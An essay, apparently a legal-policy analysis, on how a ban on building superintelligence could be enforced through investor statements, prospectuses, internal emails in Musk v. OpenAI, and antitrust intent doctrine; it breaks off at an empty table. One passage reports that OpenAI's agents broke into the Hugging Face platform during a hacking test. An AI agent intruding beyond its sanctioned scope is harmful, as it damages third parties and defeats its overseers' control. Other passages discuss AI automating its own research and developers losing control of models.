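Investors cannot sue over puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2009 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that JPMorgan Chase's description of its risk management as "highly disciplined" was puffery, and "superintelligence for everyone" might be too. A prosecutor enforcing a ban could still show the slogan to a jury, but the company's lawyers would reply that even investors were not supposed to take it literally.

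Listed companies have further protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its safe harbour blocks private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including statements of management's plans and objectives. A company qualifies if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. A plan to build superintelligence clearly fits the definition of a forward-looking statement, but a claim about what a model can already do does not. The SEC can bring a case over either kind of statement.

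The statute does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, though judges still give some weight to specific warnings in an IPO prospectus. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its IPO in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its own in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects its offering in 2027.

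| Where the statement appears | Main source of liability | Must the company have known it was false? | Statutory safe harbour for plans and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private start-up's pitch deck | Rule 10b-5 | Yes, or been reckless | No |
| Listed company's earnings call or annual report | Rule 10b-5 | Yes, or been reckless; for forecasts, actual knowledge | Yes, except in financial statements |
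| IPO roadshow video | Section 12(a)(2) of the 1933 Act | No, but reasonable care is a defence | No |
| IPO prospectus | Section 11 | No | No |

### Calls, decks and filings

Mark Zuckerberg was more precise about superintelligence with investors than with the public. His July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence left the term undefined, but on Meta's earnings call the same day he defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" and said it was in sight. That definition closely matches the first one in the US bill. On the next call, in October, he explained why Meta was building so many data centres so early. If superintelligence came soon, Meta would be ready for it, and if it came late, the company would use the spare capacity in its existing business. Under a future ban, building data centres for superintelligence would be unlawful, but building them for the existing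 business would not.

SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted the company to become the leading platform provider for "artificial superintelligence" within ten years. SoftBank mostly invests in other developers, including OpenAI, so his words would matter most under the US bill's ban on funding. Rule 10b-5 generally does not protect people who buy SoftBank's shares in Tokyo.

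Start-ups that raise money expressly to build superintelligence have fewer innocent explanations for what they tell investors. When Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024, its co-founder Daniel Gross told Reuters that investors should expect a couple of years of research before any product, so they were not funding a near-term product such as a chatbot. Reflection AI, which announced $130 million of funding in March 2025, presented autonomous coding as its route to superintelligence. A pitch like that would badly damage the example developer's best defence, because it presents the coding product as part of the plan to build superintelligence.

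OpenAI has been just as direct about automating research. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI announced its confidential filing, Altman published a statement naming the company's three big goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone. The first goal might be enough for a charge under the UK draft, depending on how much of the researcher's work humans would still approve.

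SpaceX was more guarded in its prospectus than its chief executive, Elon Musk, is elsewhere. The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines "frontier model" and "Kardashev Type II", a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star, but not AGI or superintelligence. The company describes its AI as "truth-seeking". A few months later Musk was calling SpaceX a superintelligence company, although by then the president had adopted the word.

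A prosecutor might learn more from the rest of the document. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment for AI in 2025, about four times its AI revenue. It also intends to create a "fully AI-operated software company" using a platform it is developing called Macrohard. An investigator would want to ask whether that company would build better AI, because it wouldn't necessarily do so.

Investors already compare filings with what executives say elsewhere. SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. A regulator enforcing a ban could make similar comparisons.

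### Anthropic's prospectus and roadshow

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", though "advanced AI" could mean almost anything. The filing's risk factors, where a company must list what could go wrong, include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They run to about 94 pages, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had much less to say about risks to people other than investors.

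An AI company's warning to investors that it could lose control of its models is weak evidence that the company intends to build superintelligence. Risk factors also shield companies from lawsuits, as Wang (2026) noted in a Reuters story about SpaceX, so lawyers try to cover every possibility. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned its data centres in space might never be commercially viable, though Musk was much more optimistic in public. Few readers would conclude that SpaceX expected the data centres to fail. Similarly, a careful AI company would probably warn about losing control of its models whether or not it wanted superintelligence.

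The same warnings are much better evidence of recklessness, because they show that the company knew about the risks. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. The company could reply that disclosing the risk shows that it gave it due consideration.

Some risk factors describe what is already happening. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". That statement is in a document covered by section 11, and it bears directly on the US bill's ban on systems that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Securities law pushes companies towards such admissions. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility, when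 the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. A developer whose models already do its research would take a similar risk if it said only that its models might do so in future.

Anthropic went further in its roadshow, the presentation a company gives to prospective investors before an IPO. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published a machine transcript of the video. In it, Anthropic described "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train the same model with less computing power. It expected progress to speed up "as we approach recursive self-improvement", when its AI model, Claude, would find these multipliers "entirely by itself".

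Those three words would interest a prosecutor, because the UK draft's definition of automated research depends on whether humans approve the important stages. Anthropic could answer that it was predicting what Claude would be able to do, not promising to let Claude do it. But it offered the prediction as a reason to buy shares, which suggests it meant to use the ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus the same way. In his summary, the core business plan is "closing the loop", and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for a future stage at which AI agents could build and train models themselves.

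In *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, the blogger Gruber (2026) inferred the company's aim from its finances. Working from Reuters' account of a draft prospectus, which included $518 billion of planned spending on computing and infrastructure, he argued that the offering made sense only if Anthropic was about to win a race to a "godlike" superintelligence. I doubt that a court would accept this inference. Mowshowitz put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and an investor could find that attractive without considering superintelligence.

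### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had to define AGI in legally enforceable terms because large sums depended on the definition. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" rather than by building a product, which would have changed its focus. This is quite good evidence of purpose, since OpenAI told its main investor that commercial work was a means of paying for AGI.

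Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI itself, so the companies needed a way to tell when OpenAI had built it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by comparison with human workers, which leaves much open to dispute. A 2023 agreement reportedly set a more specific test, whether OpenAI's systems had the *ability* to earn $100 billion in profit, but someone would still have had to estimate that ability.

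In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The two companies would share revenue until the panel verified such a declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

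The agreement to use a panel lasted six months. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. The Decoder also reported that the AGI clause was gone. Even with ample money and excellent lawyers, the two companies had moved to a date and a cap after trying to establish when AGI had been reached through a description, a sum of money and a panel of experts.

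An expert panel is a sensible way for legislators to have someone decide whether a finished system has crossed a line, because it takes the decision away from a company with a stake in the answer. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, while under a ban every developer would gain by denying it. But the panel in OpenAI's agreement would have judged what a system could do. The terms didn't require anyone to decide what OpenAI was trying to build, because both sides already agreed about that.

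### Checking AI claims against the work

Regulators investigate whether companies are doing the AI work they describe. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, with two investment advisers. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both claims false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

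The Delphia case is the more useful precedent for a ban. During an SEC examination in 2021, Delphia admitted that it had not used client data in this way, but it kept making the claim publicly. The SEC could compare what the firm told its examiners with what it was telling clients.

Later cases involved investors more directly. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders, because most orders still needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. He allegedly told investors that AI completed nearly all purchases automatically, although contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing them by hand.

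Investigators in these cases could check claims about present work against records of who or what did it, but a claim about what a company is *trying* to build is harder to check. The accused had done less AI work than they advertised, whereas a prosecutor enforcing a ban would be trying to show that a developer had done as much as it advertised. The cases still help that prosecutor a little because they give founders a reason not to falsely claim to be building superintelligence, though a $225,000 penalty would not deter a company raising billions.

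### Telling investors yes and the regulator no

Suppose a ban is in force and the example developer tells investors it is building superintelligence but tells the regulator it is not. The developer seems to be in legal trouble either way. If it told investors the truth, it is breaking the ban and has misled the regulator. If it lied to investors, it may have committed securities fraud.

If a company's pitch to investors is vague, the company could say that by "superintelligence" it only meant very good software. This defense works equally well against the investors and the regulator, but it weakens as the pitch becomes more specific. If the company had set aside $3 billion for an automated researcher, given a completion date, and based its revenue forecast on a system that outperforms every human expert, few judges would call the pitch puffery.

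The company might instead say that it changed its plans between the two conversations. It would then need records showing when they changed, and it could no longer use the old plan to sell shares.

If neither explanation is believable, the contradiction proves that the company misled somebody, but not whom. Founders have a reason to exaggerate when they need money and to deny the aim when they face prison. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is equally likely to be pursuing superintelligence or not. If 80% of developers pursuing it would give investors a detailed plan for it, compared with 10% of those who are not, the plan would raise the probability of the aim to 89%. If investors like such plans and penalties are small, the share of developers without the aim who would invent one might be 30% instead of 10%, and the probability would then be 73%. Both results meet the civil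 standard of proof, but neither is high enough to make a jury sure.

Under a ban, a developer that openly raised money for superintelligence would have to list prosecution among its risk factors, so few companies would state that aim in a public document. Prosecutors would more often find such plans in private pitch decks, or in filings from 2025 and 2026, when building superintelligence was still legal.

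## Internal documents, and how antitrust courts have used them

A company that stops mentioning superintelligence in public still has to tell its staff what to build, so its plans may appear in engineering roadmaps, emails about budgets or a founder's diary. People have less reason to exaggerate in these documents than in a pitch to investors, although they also joke, boast and think aloud in them. American judges have spent more than a century working out what such documents prove, mostly in antitrust cases, because a company that wants to win lawfully and one that wants an illegal monopoly write very similar emails.

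### How investigators obtain documents

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to make the other hand over documents before the trial. These include emails, chat logs, drafts and private notes, as long as they are relevant to the dispute and the cost of finding them is proportionate. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, make a company choose somebody to testify on its behalf, and send subpoenas (orders to produce evidence) to outsiders such as investors and cloud providers. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records. Google breached this duty by letting employees' chats be deleted automatically.

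Prosecutors have stronger powers than civil litigants to obtain documents, but weaker powers to compel testimony. A grand jury can subpoena a company's records, and a judge can issue a search warrant if there is probable cause to believe a search will turn up evidence of a crime. Since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), companies have had no right to withhold records on the ground that they might be incriminating. In a civil case, a lawyer can put the opposing company's president in the witness box and make him explain his diary to the jury. A prosecutor cannot do this to an executive who is on trial, because a defendant can refuse to testify.

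The inspectors in ControlAI's draft of the UK bill would face a different difficulty, because most leading developers are American. In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), British fraud investigators ordered an American engineering company to produce documents it held abroad. The UK Supreme Court ruled that their statutory power did not cover documents a foreign company held outside the UK. Unless Parliament wrote a wider power into a ban, inspectors might get the files in a developer's London office but not a roadmap kept in San Francisco.

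### What privilege withholds

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's general counsel had sent its managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The US Supreme Court held that privilege protected the answers, even those from employees well below the top, but not the underlying facts. Investigators could still ask the same managers what they had paid.

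The example developer could therefore withhold notes from its lawyers' interviews with engineers about the automated researcher, but emailing a copy of the roadmap to the legal department would not be enough to let it withhold the roadmap.

Attorney-client privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime. A company that asked its lawyers whether a project was legal would normally keep the protection, while one that asked how to disguise a superintelligence project as coding research would lose it. Prosecutors may struggle to show which kind of advice a company sought, because under *United States v. Zolin* (1989) they need some evidence of wrongdoing before a judge will read the disputed documents in private. In a superintelligence case, they might need other evidence of the company's aim before they could see the documents that might prove it.

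A company also cannot easily defend itself by citing its lawyers' good opinion of it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and the law firm WilmerHale then investigated. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, settled what the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could hear. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses say that they had consulted lawyers. She did not let them say that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation, because the jury would then have needed a second trial about the investigation. A developer accused of pursuing superintelligence would meet the same objection if it offered a law firm's report in its defense.

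### The emails of OpenAI's founders

Musk's lawsuit brought out an unusually full record of an AI developer's early aims. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, and Musk gave it about $38 million. He sued in August 2024, alleging that the others had deceived him and turned a charity into a business. Both sides agreed that the founders had wanted to build AGI. In FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial, Gonzalez Rogers listed as undisputed that the founders thought "someone other than Google" should develop AGI.

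The table lists some of the founders' emails from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and how each side might have used them if building AGI had been banned.

| Date | Writer and main reader | Words | Use to a prosecutor | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman to Musk | "create the first general AI" | States the aim before the company had anything to sell | An idea for a company that didn't exist yet |
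| June 2017 | Sutskever to Musk | "Self play as a key path to AGI" | Connects research on games with the aim | The research was also useful for games and robots |
| July 2017 | Sutskever to Musk | "Increase our GPU cluster from 600 GPUs to 5000 GPUs ASAP" | Connects a purchase with the aim | He was asking a donor for money |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman to Musk | "avoid an AGI dictatorship" | They took success seriously enough to quarrel over who would control it | They wanted to prevent a harm |
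| January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | He knew of the danger | He was arguing for more safety research |

The June 2017 email is the best example of what internal documents can add. An outsider would have seen OpenAI teaching software to play the video game Dota 2 and making simulated robots wrestle. Both projects used self-play, in which an AI system improves by competing against copies of itself. In the email, Sutskever told Musk that under self-play the only solution was "to become more and more intelligent, without bound". An inspector who saw only the computers and the game would have had no reason to suspect that Sutskever saw self-play this way.

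Sutskever's July memo, under the subject line "The business of building AGI", linked chips, hiring and funding to that goal. A prosecutor would value a document like that more than a slogan, because staff could act on it. But Sutskever was writing to the company's largest donor to ask for a much bigger budget, so he had some of the same reasons to exaggerate as a founder pitching investors.

The founders usually wrote "AGI" rather than "superintelligence". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes their goal as "better-than-human AI", which would probably meet the US bill's first definition. A defendant would point out that people, including Altman in 2025, have used "AGI" to mean something less than superintelligence.

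### Two readings of a diary

Brockman had no audience to impress in his private notes, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. The notes became some of the most important evidence in the case, although they concerned money and control more than what OpenAI would build. In September 2017, after talks about a for-profit company broke down, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that they wanted to continue with the non-profit. That November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they became a B-corp (a business with a public purpose) three months later, he added, "then it was a lie".

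Musk's side treated this as a confession, but the judge said only that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence*, 2026). At that stage she had to interpret the evidence in Musk's favour, so a possible reading was enough to send the case to a jury.

OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), it said Musk had wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit on his terms, which included two more board seats and a promise not to quit for some time. According to the company, Brockman meant that accepting the terms would be dishonest, and he and Sutskever never accepted them. The next lines of the notes support this reading, because Brockman went on to draft what they could say instead, starting with "right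 now we have these concerns".

Other lines are harder to explain away. Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He might have been imagining a future he wanted to avoid. Elsewhere in the same notes, he called converting the non-profit without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt". But a few days later he wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions".

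OpenAI also caught Musk's lawyers shortening a quotation. They wrote that Musk insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the notes of the call, he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and could take the form of a company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers used a short version of the quotation in her own order, and a jury could also pick up a misleading fragment from a party's lawyers.

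Brockman's notes are also easy to misread, because he wrote down other people's words along with his own thoughts, often without quotation marks. For example, a remark about being "very good at getting people to part with their money" was Musk's. Anyone using a chat log or notebook to prove a developer's aim would have to establish who was speaking, when, and whether they were stating a plan or arguing against one.

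The emails also counted against Microsoft, which was outside the founders' circle. In March 2018, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Gonzalez Rogers let a jury hear the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her finding of considerable evidence that Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing". An executive's emailed doubts about a partner's conduct may therefore help to prove that his own company knew of wrongdoing.

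### What happened at the trial

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a line from 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial. OpenAI's lawyers showed the jury Musk's private texts and emails to argue that he wanted power and had at first supported a for-profit company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

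On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (quoted by DW). OpenAI could point to documents about what Musk knew. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018, and Musk had complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI.

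The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so nobody has decided which reading of Brockman's notes is right. Musk promised to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The judge's pretrial rulings on evidence may be more useful to the enforcers of a ban than the verdict. She excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's social media posts explaining why he left and a newspaper's account of Altman's dismissal. But she let Musk's lawyers question two former directors about an article the directors had written. A prosecutor who wants to use a former employee's account of a laboratory's aims will usually need the employee to testify in court.

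She also allowed Stuart Russell to testify, as Musk's expert, that AI companies have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks. But she barred his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, to the extent that it relied on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, which he had not adopted as his own. The ruling would matter a great deal under a ban, because a court trying a developer for recklessness would need testimony on the size of the risk.

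### The states' lawsuits

State lawsuits may bring out more of OpenAI's documents. Eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states will presumably ask for test results, complaints, and messages about whether to release a model. Such documents could show what the company knew about its products' dangers, which is evidence for recklessness, but they would reveal little about whether it was trying to build superintelligence.

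California's lawsuit against OpenAI could come closer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. California sued on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state could reasonably demand the agents' logs, their instructions, and records of which employees supervised them. Such records would help a court decide how much independent work a company lets its systems do, which the UK draft's definition of automated research depends on.

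None of the states has to prove that OpenAI wanted superintelligence, so a judge could refuse to order the company to hand over its long-term research plans. Judges also often keep commercially sensitive documents confidential. Brockman's notes were under seal, and the public learned of the first extracts because lawyers and the judge quoted them.

### Attempted monopolization

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to monopolize a market or attempt to do so, even if the attempt has not yet succeeded. Prosecutors rarely bring criminal charges under it, so most of the rules come from civil cases, which have a lower standard of proof.

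The Supreme Court explained the role of intent in *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1905). The government had accused the largest meatpackers of agreeing, among other things, not to bid against one another for livestock. The meatpackers answered that many of their alleged acts were lawful taken separately. Justice Holmes replied that "the plan may make the parts unlawful". He reasoned that when someone's acts are not enough to produce a monopoly without further acts, an intent to bring it about is needed to create a "dangerous probability" that it will happen.

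Dual-purpose research raises the same problem, because buying chips, hiring engineers and training a coding model are lawful acts whose effects depend on what the developer does next. Evidence of the developer's intent helps a court predict those next steps.

In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the Supreme Court held that intent alone does not prove attempted monopolization. The McQuillans had distributed products made from a shock-absorbing polymer until the manufacturer gave their business to another distributor. A jury found attempted monopolization, and the appeals court let it infer a dangerous probability that the defendants would gain monopoly power from their unfair conduct alone. The Supreme Court reversed, requiring proof of anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability of achieving monopoly power. To assess that probability, a court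 must look at the market and at the defendant's power in it.

### From Alcoa to Microsoft

Courts require less proof of intent when a company already has a monopoly. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually known as Alcoa, the company supplied more than 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Judge Learned Hand required no proof of specific intent, because "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". He found the necessary intent in the company's conduct, writing that nothing had forced Alcoa to "keep doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field".

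Hand's remark fits aluminium better than AI. Nobody supplies 90% of a country's ingot by accident, but a developer might reach superintelligence through ordinary improvements and learn of it only from tests. His use of capacity as evidence is also open to criticism, since a well-run company would build new plants to meet demand whether or not it wanted to exclude its rivals.

Forty-four years later, Judge Frank Easterbrook wanted courts to ignore intent in such cases. In *A.A. Poultry Farms v. Rose Acre Farms* (1989), egg producers complained that a large rival was selling eggs too cheaply. They won before a jury, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the appeals court agreed with him. Easterbrook thought evidence of intent mostly reveals a "greed-driven desire to succeed and glee at a rival's predicament", both of which benefit consumers. He complained that lawyers "rummage through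 business records" for remarks that will sound aggressive to a jury, which makes trials more expensive and verdicts less accurate.

Arithmetic supports his complaint. Suppose an ordinary AI company has 2,000 employees who each send 50 messages a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 25 million messages. If only one in a million sounds like a plan to build superintelligence, investigators will find about 25 of them every year. A handful of alarming messages would therefore prove almost nothing about the company. Investigators would need to know whether anyone with authority sent them and whether anyone acted on them.

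But Easterbrook's rule goes too far if insiders understand their business better than judges do. An executive who expects a tactic to destroy a rival may well be right. Justice Brandeis made this point in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), writing that a good intention will not save a harmful restraint, but that knowing the intent may help a court "to interpret facts and to predict consequences".

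A federal appeals court in Washington took Brandeis's approach in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001). The judges said they were concerned with the effect of a monopolist's conduct, and that intent was relevant only insofar as it helped them understand the likely effect. They used internal documents for that purpose. Microsoft had offered tools for writing programs in Java, a language meant to work on any operating system, but developers who relied on these tools could unknowingly produce programs that ran properly only on Windows. Microsoft's objective, according to one of its documents, was to "kill cross-platform Java". The court took this and similar messages as confirmation that the company had meant to deceive developers.

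But the government lost its separate claim that Microsoft had attempted to monopolize the market for web browsers. Despite many hostile emails about the rival browser Netscape, the court reversed the finding against Microsoft because the government had not properly defined that market or shown that barriers would keep new competitors out.

### Candid emails in the case against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, had equally quotable evidence against Meta. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete". In 2012, shortly before Meta bought Instagram, he wrote about neutralizing a potential competitor. Meta later bought WhatsApp as well. The FTC sued in 2020, accusing Meta of maintaining an illegal monopoly by buying companies that threatened it.

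Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025) explains that the FTC had failed to prove that "personal social networking" was a market separate from social media in general, or that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling. Competition from TikTok was a large part of the reason. Some of Meta's internal documents helped its case because they showed how worried the company was about TikTok.

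The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026. Koenig's *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (2026) reported that observers thought the ruling would be hard to overturn. In its May brief, the agency argued that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not at the time of trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the appeal, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) announced a brief supporting Meta on 27 August, when the appeal was still pending.

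The argument about dates would be even more important under a superintelligence ban. More than four years passed between the FTC's complaint and the trial. An AI system that looked dangerously advanced when a prosecutor brought charges might be ordinary by the time of trial, and jurors could find it hard to believe that anyone had feared it. For a criminal charge, the statute should specify that the danger is judged as of the time of the conduct. An order to stop work should depend on the current danger.

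### Applying the attempt test to superintelligence

A legislature could copy the *Spectrum Sports* test and make it an offence to attempt to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to prove suspicious conduct, a specific intent to build it, and a dangerous probability of success. The UK draft's intentional offence lacks the third requirement, so a start-up with no chance of success could be guilty.

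For the first element, antitrust courts look for conduct that excludes rivals by means other than a better product. In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. Refusing these sales made little sense unless the owner wanted to weaken its competitor.

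The equivalent in AI would be work that makes little commercial sense except as a step towards superintelligence. If the example developer took its best engineers off a profitable coding product to work on a system it never planned to sell, it would need to explain why. So would a company that hid its test results from inspectors. But the comparison with *Aspen* is less helpful for start-ups. Investors in AI accept years of losses in the hope of ordinary commercial success, so a loss-making project is not suspicious by itself.

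The second element is the aim, and the AI documents have the same defect as the egg producers' evidence. In his July 2017 memo, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to "have the best AI results each year" and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". A company that wanted only to sell the best translation software could have written the same things. Under a ban, an engineer might write that her team will build "the smartest model anyone has ever seen", and she might mean only the company's next product.

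In antitrust, a lawful competitor and an unlawful one can both want to win all the customers, and the law distinguishes them mainly by their methods. The prosecutor has an advantage here, because a developer that wants superintelligence has a different goal from one that wants a better model. Their documents may reveal the difference if they state how capable the system is supposed to become. A target of "20% fewer coding errors" fits an ordinary product. A plan to let the automated researcher choose its own experiments and train its own successors, without human approval, goes well beyond what a coding product needs. Investigators should therefore look for specifications and milestones before boasts.

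The third element is the hardest to apply to superintelligence. Antitrust courts often begin with the defendant's share of the market. In *M & M Medical Supplies v. Pleasant Valley Hospital* (1992), a federal appeals court in Richmond suggested that judges should presumptively reject a claim of attempted monopolization if the share is below 30%, usually reject it between 30% and 50%, and treat the conduct as an attempt above 50% if the other elements are present. These figures are rough, but a company can compare its own market share with them.

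For superintelligence, a court could consider how a developer's models perform on the precursor skills, how much of the developer's research those models already do, and which problems its engineers think they still have to solve. The engineers' forecasts would be tempting evidence, but a judge in 2017 would have had no good way to tell which of Sutskever's to believe. In a memo that year, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which was badly wrong. He also thought that computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that the right algorithm would take another two to four. That forecast pointed to AGI between 2023 and 2025, which looks much more reasonable now that Brockman has said OpenAI's Astra could qualify as AGI.

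Insiders also disagree with one another. In a Microsoft email that came out at the trial, Scott wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. A developer could offer messages like this to show that the danger was remote, or that it had sincerely believed the danger was remote.

A legislature might reasonably accept a much lower probability for superintelligence than for a monopoly. Courts can break up a monopoly, though they seldom do, but they may have no such remedy for a system that nobody can control. Holmes also supplied an argument for a lower threshold in *Commonwealth v. Kennedy* (1897), when he was still a judge in Massachusetts. A man had put rat poison on another man's moustache cup, though it may not have been enough to kill. Holmes upheld the conviction for attempted murder and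 said that liability could begin further from success for grave crimes than for lighter ones. If 5% were enough for superintelligence, though, experts would have to distinguish 5% from 1%, with no record of past cases to help them.

### Where the comparison with antitrust fails

Antitrust judges can treat intent as secondary because they can measure an existing market, with its prices, customers and competitors. Economists can check a theory against sales figures. In the *Microsoft* case, the company had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. Even with such data, the FTC and Meta spent nearly five years arguing about which apps belonged in the same market.

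A judge who followed the *Microsoft* approach would use a developer's intent only to predict the effects of its work. She would have few other facts to check that prediction against, because a system that nobody has built has no market share to observe. A superintelligence case would therefore have to rely much more on documents about aims than an antitrust case does, even though antitrust judges learned to be wary of them.

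The consequences of a mistake are also different. Easterbrook worried that juries would punish hard competition and leave customers paying more for eggs. A court that misread an AI company's emails could imprison someone for building a coding assistant, or allow work to continue on a system that nobody could stop. Antitrust law offers little guidance on balancing those two errors, because judges in antitrust cases have usually been able to wait and see what happened to prices.

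## Computing power, hiring and research direction

A developer trying to build superintelligence has to rent chips, hire engineers and decide what its models should work on, even if its emails never mention the goal. These choices are expensive, so a company is less likely to make them for show than to exaggerate in a speech. But nearly all of them also suit a company that only wants to sell better software. The table shows how well each kind of conduct distinguishes between the two aims.

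| Indicator | Who can observe it | Innocent explanation | How well it separates the two aims |
|---|---|---|---|
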